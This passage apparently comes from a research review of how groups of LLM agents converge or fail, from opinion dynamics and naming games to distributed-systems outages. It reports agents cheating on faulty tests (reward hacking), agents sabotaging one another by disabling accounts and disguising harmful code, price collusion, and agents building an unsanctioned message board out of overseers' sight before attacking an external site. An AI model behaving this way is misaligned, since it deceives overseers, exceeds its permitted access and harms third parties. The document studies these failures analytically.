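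The two stronger models did best on tasks that a group can solve by spreading one proposal through the network. Agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, which helps with such tasks but also spreads mistakes. In colouring, neighbours that act at the same time have to choose different colours, which is when the simple colouring program can fail. Some groups settled on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, agents followed strategies they had never mentioned to their neighbours. Larger networks were harder, and with 100 agents Gemini 2.0 Flash solved almost nothing on any task.

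These models are no longer current, and the table shows how much a stronger model can improve the results. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) compares seven models on a task in which agents divide goals among themselves. With five of the models, the agents settled more than 90% of their conflicts in the first round, compared with 70.7% and 60.6% for the two Llama models. Agents using the two Gemma 4 models finished in just under 13.8 steps on average, compared with 13.2 for the best possible assignment and 16.1 for a simple rule without a language model. The Llama agents did worse than the simple rule.

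In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents fail because they do not know a good method. They gave agents in networks of 16 a method that works. An ordinary program using this method solved every colouring, matching and vertex-cover problem in which local choices are enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents given the complete method in pseudocode still made errors. In colouring, their average error score was equivalent to about one clashing pair, compared with two or three for agents without guidance. In matching, they did worse than agents without guidance. Describing only the method's helper functions usually worked better. A proof that an algorithm converges therefore does not guarantee that language-model agents given the algorithm will converge.

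### When an agreement is stable enough to use

Ruan and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The three models converged after an average of 2.0 rounds on school arithmetic and 2.3 on general knowledge, but took 4.1 on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. A fixed limit of three rounds would therefore waste time on the easy questions and cut off many discussions of the hard ones.

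The Aegean protocol can instead use two thresholds, accepting an answer once at least α agents have given it in β consecutive rounds. With both thresholds at 2, after the majority of the three agents moved from 17 to 13, at least two agents would have to give 13 again in the next round before the protocol accepted it.

This rule detects a pause in the changes, which may not last. If a majority has a 10% chance of dissolving in each round, however long it has lasted, an answer that has just met the threshold still has a 10% chance of losing its majority in the next round. A higher β filters out majorities that tend to be short-lived, but every extra round takes time. In an AIME round, the slowest model took 371 seconds and the fastest took 6.

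The right threshold also depends on the models and the task, so one that suits one group may be too low for another. When DeepSeek-R1 and the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B exchanged answers, DeepSeek-R1 changed 1 of its 100 answers on general knowledge and 10 of its 90 on the AIME, while Llama changed 70 of its 90 on the AIME.

### Opinions that lose track of where they started

Many questions have no answer that can be checked, but one can still measure whether agents come to share an opinion. In the DeGroot model, a standard model of opinion formation, each agent's opinion is a number. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions.

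Suppose agent A gives its own opinion a weight of 80% and B's 20%, while B gives its own 60% and A's 40%. A starts at 1, fully in favour, and B at 0, fully against. After one round they are at 0.8 and 0.4, and after two at 0.72 and 0.56. Both converge to 2/3, closer to A's starting point because A gives its own opinion more weight than B does.

The gap between them shrinks to 40% of its size in each round. This factor, 0.4, is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights, written λ₂. In larger networks, the absolute value of λ₂ sets the long-run rate at which disagreement fades, with a halving time of

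ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds. This is about three rounds if |λ₂| is 0.8 and nearly seven if it is 0.9. Networks with more links generally have a smaller |λ₂| and reach agreement sooner.

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues tested both predictions with groups of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents. The agents discussed topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds, mostly on random networks. Each agent started for, against or neutral on the topic and had instructions on how much weight to give its own previous opinion. A separate model then scored every statement, and the researchers rescaled the scores to a 0–1 range.

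In discussions of bitcoin, the standard deviation of the agents' opinions fell exponentially from about 0.4 to about 0.1, and the halving times measured across networks closely matched the formula's predictions. The agents agreed less closely when their instructions did not state exact weights, with an average final standard deviation of 0.165, compared with 0.083 when the weights were stated.

Yazici and colleagues used the agents' starting opinions and weights to predict whether they would end up for, neutral on or against the topic. Their predictions were right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. They also ran 150 experiments on bitcoin and veganism in which most agents started on the same side. Groups that started against bitcoin tended to stay against it, but groups that started in favour could turn against it. On veganism, agents tended to move in favour.

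*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), a theoretical analysis, offers an explanation in which each exchange between two agents shifts the group's average opinion slightly, in a direction that depends on the language model. Suppose each exchange raises the average confidence in a claim by half a percentage point. A group that starts at 60% reaches certainty after 80 exchanges, and one that starts at 10% gets there after 180. The starting confidence affects only how long this takes, so the group becomes certain even if the claim is false and the group initially doubted it.

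This is convergence in one sense, since very different starting states lead to the same end state. But nobody specified that end state. It reflects the model's bias, and the operator may not know what it is until the group reaches it. Discussion might remove a false opinion that a fault planted in such a group, but it could remove a true opinion just as easily.

The starting state matters more in some settings. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) used a neutral topic to limit the effect of the language models' prior knowledge. Classical opinion-dynamics models described the changes in opinion well, and agents with extreme views kept more of their initial opinions. By contrast, *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds a term for biases that do not depend on the initial opinions, because the classical equations omit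 them.

Groups of agents do not always agree. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which networks of agents split after researchers induced confirmation bias, and others in which agents formed echo chambers.

### End states that depend on the model

The model also affects how agents end up talking. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) compared seven models in 20-turn debates between two agents on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its content and style, then subtracted the topic's average.

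When two copies of the same model debated, the conversations started out similar and then moved towards a region typical of that model. This also happened when neither agent had a side to defend. In selected cases, three runs with different random seeds ended in similar regions. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, for example, while Grok 4.1 stayed argumentative.

It is less clear how distinct these regions are. Ko and Geiping score each model by taking the average squared distance from its endpoints to those of the nearest other model and dividing by the spread of its own endpoints. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, and the models score between 1.50 and 4.08. But the distance between two sets of points already includes the spread within each set, so the score cannot fall below 1, and two models with the same distribution of endpoints would score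 2. Four of the eight scores, which include one from a shorter test of Claude Opus, are below 2. The diverging conversations are better evidence than this score.

When different models debated each other, their endpoints were 23.6% closer together on average than when each debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds. Replacing one model in a group can therefore change where the group ends up, even if the instructions stay the same.

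A conversation can also settle into a cycle. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment in which a model that repeatedly paraphrased a text ended up alternating between two versions, like the town whose citizens change parties every day.

### Conventions and the minorities that overturn them

For some tasks it does not matter what a group agrees on, as long as everyone agrees. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies one such task, the naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list of letters. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 otherwise. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and its instructions do not mention the larger group.

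Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten names reached a shared convention with all four models tested. This took about 15 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3, and longer with Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also converged.

The agents came to favour some names over others, even when they had no preference at first. In one experiment with Llama 3.1, where the only names were Q and M, agents with empty memories chose each about half the time, but a bias appeared by the third interaction. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M 84.8% of the time. When the letters were swapped, agents chose Q only 45.1% of the time, whereas unbiased agents would have chosen it 84.8% of the time. Small differences like this accumulated until groups favoured M. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would not have revealed this bias.

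Other researchers objected that training data could explain the results, and that it was trivial for agents to keep using a name that had worked. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original team answers that these objections overlook the collective bias and the effect of committed minorities. The bias matters to a designer whatever its source, because the group reaches the same end state either way.

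Not every group settles on a single convention. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports that groups of 50 to 150 agents always settled on one when any two agents could interact. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), which used two types of network, the typical run had three or fewer conventions left after about 200 rounds, but only a minority of runs reached a single convention. The network also affects how fast groups converge. For three of the four models in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), groups converged fastest when every agent was linked to every other.

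Group size can matter because agents respond less strongly to a majority in a larger group. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) discusses a rule that De Marzo, Castellano and García proposed for groups choosing between two opinions. If m is the majority's lead as a share of the group, an agent adopts the majority opinion with probability

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where β now measures how strongly agents follow the majority. With β = 2, a lead of 20% grows to 38% on average when all agents choose again, then to about 64%, and levels off near 96%. With β = 0.5, the same lead shrinks to 10%, then 5%, and disappears. Consensus therefore requires β to be above 1. If β falls as groups grow, there is a critical size beyond which the group no longer reaches consensus.

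Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents it takes to overturn an established convention. They added agents that always used the other name, a simple kind of Byzantine agent. In one Llama 3 group of 48, a single such agent (about 2%) was enough, while a Llama 2 group of 24 required 67%. Groups gave up a convention more easily when they were biased against its name.

*Indirect tipping* (2026) finds that the critical share also varies with group size. Designers would have to measure it for each model, group size and pair of names, whereas they know the one-third limit for Byzantine agreement in advance.

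Some groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker name even when no committed agents were present. If the legitimate set consists of every configuration in which all agents use the same name, closure fails. If it consists only of agreement on the stronger name, closure may hold, but then the model's bias determines the legitimate set.

### What a few hundred runs can establish

Experiments test only a few of the starting configurations that a convergence theorem covers. If agents choose between two names and remember five interactions, each agent's full memory can take 1,024 forms, so a group of 24 has about 10^72 configurations. Ashery and colleagues started such groups with empty memories or with everyone using the same name. Runs that start with empty memories pass through many mixed states before reaching consensus, so they provide some evidence about those states. But a fault or an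 attacker could create combinations of memories that no ordinary run produces.

Even if all 40 runs of an experiment succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. More runs would narrow this uncertainty, but only for the kinds of starting state that the researchers sample. If a few rare starting states always lead to failure, random sampling may never find them, whereas an attacker can look for them. Most of these experiments also have all agents act together or pair them at random, so they do not test the worst order of actions a scheduler could choose.

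Short runs also provide little evidence about closure. AgentsNet and the experiments by Anand and Pappas check only whether the final answers agree, not whether the agreement would last. Suppose a settled group has a 1% chance of leaving its consensus in each round. A 30-round run would have a 74% chance of showing no change, but over 1,000 rounds the group would almost certainly leave at least once.

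The agents in some of these experiments also forget quickly, which may make recovery look easier than it would be in practice. In the naming game, five new interactions replace an agent's entire memory. Anand and Pappas show each agent only the previous round's numbers. A false entry soon disappears from such a short memory unless other agents have already acted on it, but an agent that keeps notes for months may read the same false entry every day.

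## Experiments on how failures arise and spread in groups of agents

Most groups in the last section started from ordinary states, and researchers watched to see whether they would agree. In other experiments, researchers try to cause failures by giving agents incompatible orders, making them compete for something scarce, or planting a bad example to see whether it spreads. The failures break different parts of a stabilization guarantee. Closure fails if a group leaves a good state without any outside fault. Convergence fails if a group never reaches a good state or cannot return to one. A group may also settle reliably in a state that its designer would reject.

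### Catalogues of failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first empirically grounded taxonomy of failures in teams of language-model agents. With six expert annotators, they examined recorded runs of seven popular multi-agent frameworks. The taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the work. The teams failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks, depending on the framework. They used models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

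MAST's failure categories have remained in use longer than its numbers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses them to classify errors by agents that estimated probabilities together. In one case, a correct minority view was abandoned after other agents criticized it. In another, agents late in a sequence did not check whether the earlier ones had any real evidence. A third case did not fit any single MAST mode well.

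MAST describes whole runs, so it cannot be used to test whether someone has correctly identified the step that caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides a benchmark for this, in which experts mark the step they consider responsible and explain why. The benchmark allows for failures with more than one reasonable answer.

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, extended the approach to agents that work for different people or companies and cannot see one another's files. They derived 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. The failures concern finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, checking claims, and conduct. Software did much of the labelling, and each model ran only in the agent software that suited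 it, so the study supports claims about which failures occur but not about how often.

### How a planted cheat spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments, changing one detail at a time to see what difference it made, which a catalogue cannot show. In most of them, Vaid planted a bad example among the agents and watched what followed, so these experiments are the closest thing so far to a stabilization test for language-model agents.

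Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests, so the software accepted code that cheated and rejected correct code.

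If a configuration is legitimate when no agent cheats, closure failed before Vaid planted anything. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The team agents left the legitimate set because a sentence in their instructions accurately explained that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when team agents worked without it, only 4 of 68 did.

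The table shows how often agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna cheated, depending on what they saw. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| The same, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
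| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

Correcting the record reduced cheating but did not stop it. In the audit experiment, 96% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so after reading that the acceptance had been a mistake. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the results cheated. One explanation is that agents treat the label as permission but learn how to cheat from the code. Since every correct solution fails, a teammate's cheat may be the only working example an agent has seen. Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheat from the record would stop the spread.

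Warnings worked best before the software had accepted the cheat. When the record was unlabelled and contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning in the team chat, and 2 after two. The warning's location also mattered, since an honest agent's note in the record, above its own code, made almost no difference.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, which makes it a simple Byzantine participant rather than a transient fault, so these networks test whether the damage stays near its source. On one programming problem the damage spread further, and the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds and was still rising when the experiment ended. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

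The planted cheater can explain only a small part of the initial 11%. Only about six of the 191 live agents in each network (3%) could see the planted cheat in the first round. Others may have cheated because they saw honest work fail the faulty test. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail it, compared with none when the record was empty. Honest work that the check wrongly rejects can therefore push a group out of the legitimate set.

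Other results suggest that the contagion has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. With GPT-5.6-luna, the habit of cheating stayed mostly in the agent's context. When the same conversation continued to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had started with an empty record. Replacing the context therefore removed most of the effect, which is consistent with treating the context as corrupted state and the frozen weights as an intact program.

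On the second problem Vaid used in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The cheat never spread there, so whether a bad example spreads also depends on the task. The result does not show that a corrupted group recovered, since each agent worked on only one problem.

### Correct answers that do not survive the group

A group can also lose a correct answer that one of its members has already found. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, staged 15 kinds of failure, usually with three to ten runs per condition. In one test, five agents took turns choosing a treatment for a patient. The second recommended the plan supported by clinical guidelines. The third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a worse one. The last two agents, an auditor and a summarizer, chose the right plan in all ten runs. But when their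 instructions described the third agent as highly experienced, they chose the wrong plan in all ten, even though the instructions also warned that authorities can be wrong.

Majorities can have a similar effect, and deferring to one can correct a bad starting state or spoil a good one. In another test, ten agents advised a moderator on how to fix a phone that overheated. The analysts among them had read customer reviews and wanted to slow the processor, while the engineers had found the software bug causing the problem. When seven of the ten were analysts, a moderator who initially favoured the software fix abandoned it in all four runs. When seven were engineers, a moderator who initially favoured slowing the processor switched to the software fix in three of four runs.

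Huang and colleagues also attribute a third result to majorities, in which a summarizing agent accepted a false news story in six of ten runs. Their figures only partly support this explanation, because in four of those six runs, more of the agents' judgments were that the story was fake than that it was true. Something other than a simple majority must have swayed the summarizer in those four runs. The false story came from well-known outlets with many views, which may have influenced the summarizer more than the number of agents on each side.

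A model can lose a safeguard when it is placed in a group. GPT-4o asked for clarification when it received ambiguous travel or trading requests directly. In a travel pipeline and a trading pipeline built on the same model, the agent that received the request never asked for clarification, and the later agents did not make up for this.

### Groups that do not settle

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model were each told to rewrite the same server program in a different language, so no outcome could satisfy all their orders. At first, none of them knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to fight back. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised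 harmful code as another agent's work.

Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, where all the agents agreed to stand down or to some other solution. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out by force or did not settle. Even with the more capable models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, in some episodes one agent locked the others out by force, then later restored their access and agreed to a truce.

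If the designer defined legitimate states as those that satisfy all three orders, there would be none, because the program cannot be entirely in three languages. The group can settle only if some agents give up their orders or lose the ability to carry them out. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their users' orders. The agent working in Rust had looked for a criterion that would seem neutral but favour Rust. A lockout may be as stable as a truce, so a test that checks only whether the fighting stops cannot distinguish them.

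Agents may also fail to find a solution that exists. Huang and colleagues had three agents divide three steps of a project among themselves, speaking in turn for up to five rounds. The project succeeded if each agent took a different step, but some steps offered more reward for the time than others. The agents failed to cover all three steps in 9 of 18 runs. In the three runs where two of the steps were clearly unattractive, the agents failed every time because each held out for someone else to take those steps.

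Mediation seemed to help when three agents with conflicting values negotiated over a cultural festival. Without a mediator, only one of three groups reached the required agreement score of 8 out of 10, and it did not stay there. When a summarizing agent also proposed compromises, all three groups soon passed 8 and stayed above it. But the same agent assigned the scores, so it was partly judging its own proposals.

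Agents can also fail because they are too similar, like the identical machines in a ring that cannot break their symmetry. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of changes to the shared code) "mvp-game-loop". If they had chosen independently from a thousand equally likely names, the chance of even two agents choosing the same one would have been only about one in three.

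Such similarity does more harm when agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and no other means of coordinating. The agents soon started programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Network designers avoid such jams by having each machine wait a random time before retrying, but this works only if the delays differ.

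Disagreements can accumulate as groups grow. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game in a shared repository. To add code, an agent opened a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the main version. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of pull requests merged fell steeply as the groups grew. Eighty agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but many conflicted with one another and the agents abandoned them. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

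Newer models merged most of their proposals, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely because their agents avoided one another's files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. No group produced a good game. The games did not run at human speed, and players could hardly understand the interfaces. A high merge rate is therefore a poor definition of legitimacy.

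Agents did better when they did not depend on one another's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, using a shared forum and reviewing one another's findings. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately in places chosen for them found 21. The comparison is uneven because the group used about four times as much text and found roughly half of its flaws outside those places. Within those places, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. The two methods had only 12 findings in common, so coordination helped the agents look in different places.

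### A town that does not adjust

A group of agents can also appear stable when it has failed to converge. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated part of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents that could work, shop, run businesses and set wages and prices. The researchers compared runs in which a tourist arrived every two hours on average with runs in which six arrived every hour.

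With twelve times as many tourists, businesses took in 4.62 times as much revenue. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each earned about three times as much. But total wages rose by only 3%, which could easily be due to chance, so wages fell from 90% to 20% of revenue. The agents changed only about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices.

Gifts of money also had little effect. Twenty randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, and after 13 simulated days they still held 96.7% of the money.

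If the designer wants wages and prices to reflect demand, a change in demand makes the old wages and prices illegitimate even though nobody has changed them, and the group must adjust them to recover. In this experiment, they mostly stayed the same. It is unclear how much of this was due to the agents. They used the price-setting command about 18 times in a run of roughly 28,000 commands, and the simulation itself made the initial prices sticky. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether reminding business owners that they could raise wages would have changed the result.

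### Stable states that nobody would choose

In a Bertrand game, sellers of identical goods set their prices and the cheapest seller gets the sale. In a single round, competition should push the price down to about cost. But if the same sellers meet repeatedly, they can keep it higher, because a seller that undercuts the others can expect them to cut their prices too. Anthropic ran this game with three to eight agents that all paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list of prices.

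Anthropic counts both cases as collusion. The evidence for the second case is weaker, because competing sellers of identical goods also end up with identical prices. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far these prices were above cost, which Anthropic does not report.

Other experiments found less collusion. Huang and colleagues had three sellers with a cost of 10 trade for ten rounds, and counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions recommended thinking long-term, and in three of five when they also gave the sellers a patient personality. A difference as large as that between none and three would occur by chance about one time in six. In the markets that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, no model colluded without a prompt suggesting it.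 With such a prompt, some models colluded in almost every market, while others consistently refused. The tendency to collude therefore depends on the model and on how the market works.

Huang and colleagues also tested a shared computer, for which a short calculation shows why good intentions may not be enough. Five agents each request between 2 and 8 units of computing power. If the total X is at most 20, all of them get what they asked for. Otherwise, each agent's request is multiplied by

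(20/X)²

If all five ask for 4, each gets 4. If one then asks for 8, it gets about 5.6 and the others get 2.8. An agent that cares only about its own share does best by asking for 8, whatever the others do. The game's only equilibrium is therefore for all five to ask for 8, and converging to it would halve each agent's share to 2. Agents whose instructions put the shared limit first did better than those told to put their own work first, but no version of the instructions eliminated the losses over five rounds.

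A group may also settle on the wrong answer even though its members together have all the information they need. Anthropic tested this by giving four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates or investments. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but some agents held private facts that should have decided the matter. In 400 episodes per model, the agents held a discussion and then voted. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using other models 17% to 36% of the time. Choosing at random would have given 50%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

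Trusting other agents more would not solve this in general, because some tasks require an agent to discount a source. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have spotted the liar by comparing them. Mythos 5 chose well about 85% of the time however often the scout lied, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The group discussion requires an agent to believe one dissenter against an apparent consensus, so making agents more or less trusting across the board would improve one result at the expense of the other.

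The agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues observed rarely collected the evidence needed to tell these cases apart. In more than 2,500 runs, no agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of them. Agents that noticed a contradiction often did nothing about it. When several agents in such a group agree, they may all be repeating one unchecked statement.

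Matching records are also weak evidence that agents behaved well. In one scenario, a client's agent and a supplier's agent settled a dispute over a service failure. Both filed the same $24,000 figure and passed all ten checks of the outcome, but the supplier's agent had disclosed confidential information about the failure's cause. In contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements had matching records but gave the two sides a smaller combined gain than was possible.

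### How the staging shapes the results

The length of an experiment can change its conclusion. In the simulated town, the correlation between the agents' starting and final wealth was 0.964 after two weeks, which suggests that their wealth ranks hardly change, but it was 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 in the only run that lasted 26 weeks. Vaid's networks ran for five rounds and the price experiments by Huang and colleagues for ten, so neither can show how such groups behave in the long run.

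Some failures come partly from the simulated environment. In the town, 94% to 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could have. The researchers chose that limit, so the failure rate does not measure social skill. However, agents received the same plain error message thousands of times and showed no measurable shift away from sending invitations.

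Results for one model may not carry over to another model or setting. When Regmi and colleagues replaced the town's model, every outcome they compared changed, and median wealth fell by 23%. Removing the agents' memory tools had no detectable effect on the economy, but this comparison used only six matched pairs of runs per condition. Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, but the Claude model in Vaid's own tests never copied one. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they do not show that either company's models are generally safer in groups.

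Most of Anthropic's groups were made up of copies of one model. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more in behaviour, because they will have different histories and makers. This variety might reduce collisions such as the shared branch name, but it could also make truces harder to reach. The 98% figure comes from groups of three Mythos 5 agents, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if one of them were Opus 4.6.

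Researchers also decide how often the trigger occurs. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and Anthropic wrote the incompatible orders. The resulting percentages measure what happens once such a situation exists, not how common it is outside the laboratory. Anthropic designed the language-migration experiment after observing similar behaviour in a real deployment, so such situations do occur in practice.

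## Records of coordination failures in running systems

Records of systems in everyday use can cover days or weeks and include failures that nobody planned, whereas researchers running an experiment choose the disturbance and when to stop watching. The best-understood failures involve ordinary programs, because engineers could trace them to particular rules. Records of AI agents are newer and harder to interpret. In the best-documented case, agents built a new unsanctioned message board two days after their operator erased the old one.

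### Loops and overloads in ordinary programs

On October 27, 1980, the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, stopped working for several hours. Eric Rosen explained the failure the next year in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (RFC 789). Every node regularly sent out an update about its links, and the other nodes kept the newest update and passed it on. Each node numbered its updates from 0 to 63, then started again at 0. When a node compared two updates, it treated the one with the higher number as newer if the gap was at most 32. If the gap was larger, it assumed the count had started again and treated the one with the lower number as newer.

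Faulty hardware apparently dropped bits from one node's update, so three versions of it, numbered 8, 40 and 44, were circulating in the network. By the rule, 44 is newer than 40, 40 is newer than 8, and 8 is newer than 44, because 8 and 44 are 36 apart. Another version could always replace the one a node held, and the node then passed the replacement on. Handling these updates left the nodes with too little capacity for ordinary traffic.

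The fault left the program intact, yet the network could not recover. Each of the three comparisons was reasonable by itself, but together they formed a cycle, so no quantity could decrease at every step, which a convergence proof requires. Restarting a node did not help because its neighbours sent it the same updates again. Engineers had to change the program so that nodes ignored everything from the source of those updates. In 1983, Radia Perlman published a self-stabilizing replacement in which the count does not wrap around and old updates expire.

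Two programs can also drive each other away from any sensible state without a fault. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen described two sellers on Amazon who were each asking more than a million dollars for a book about flies. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first, perhaps because that seller did not own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if a customer ordered it. In each cycle, the price therefore grew by a factor of

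1.2706 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.268

A book that starts at $100 passes $23 million after about 52 cycles. The real price peaked at $23,698,655.93 before the first seller cut it to $106.23.

Either rule would have been harmless if the other seller's price had stayed fixed. To stop the growth, the second multiplier would have had to be at most 1/0.9983, or about 1.0017, but neither seller could tell this from its own rule. A price ceiling in either program would also have stopped the growth, although the book's price would then have stayed at the ceiling.

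A third kind of failure begins with a brief fault and continues after the fault has ended. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev et al., 2021) calls this a metastable failure. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second and normally receives 280, and users' programs retry once when a request times out. If a short fault makes every request time out, the load doubles to 560. The database falls so far behind that requests keep timing out, which keeps the load at 560. To end the overload, operators have to switch off the retries or cut the original traffic below 150 requests a second. At 280 requests a second, the system can therefore remain in either a working state or an overloaded one. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022) attributes at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to failures of this kind.

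Another outage at Amazon Web Services, in October 2025, combined outdated information with an overload. According to the company's summary, several copies of a program maintained the internet addresses of a database service by applying plans. One copy fell behind, so its check that its plan was the newest was out of date by the time it applied the plan. It replaced a newer plan with its old one just as another copy was deleting old plans. This left the service with no addresses, and staff had to repair it because none of the copies could.

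When the database was working again, a second system had to renew its claims on a very large number of servers. The renewals took so long that they expired before the system could complete them, and it queued them again. Engineers broke this loop by limiting new work and restarting machines.

Robotaxis caused a similar backlog in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a human first. Waymo wrote afterwards that its cars had passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that a spike in requests had delayed the replies and added to congestion. Each request was a sensible precaution on its own, but the cars ran the same software and met the same problem at the same time, so their requests overloaded the people answering them. Waymo suspended its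 service that evening, so nobody knows whether the backlog would have cleared by itself.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, when the agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. It traces the agents' communication to May 12, when an agent in training needed a file it could not reach. The agent left a note on an internal service that supplied agents with software packages, reasoning that another agent might have the file. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, until the notes amounted to a message board.

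On June 27, a monitoring tool noticed unusual traffic. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Late on July 4, the agents overloaded the service and it failed. OpenAI took it offline on July 5 and switched to a fresh copy on July 6, which erased the messages. It also fixed the weaknesses it had found, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or its significance. The evaluations resumed on July 7.

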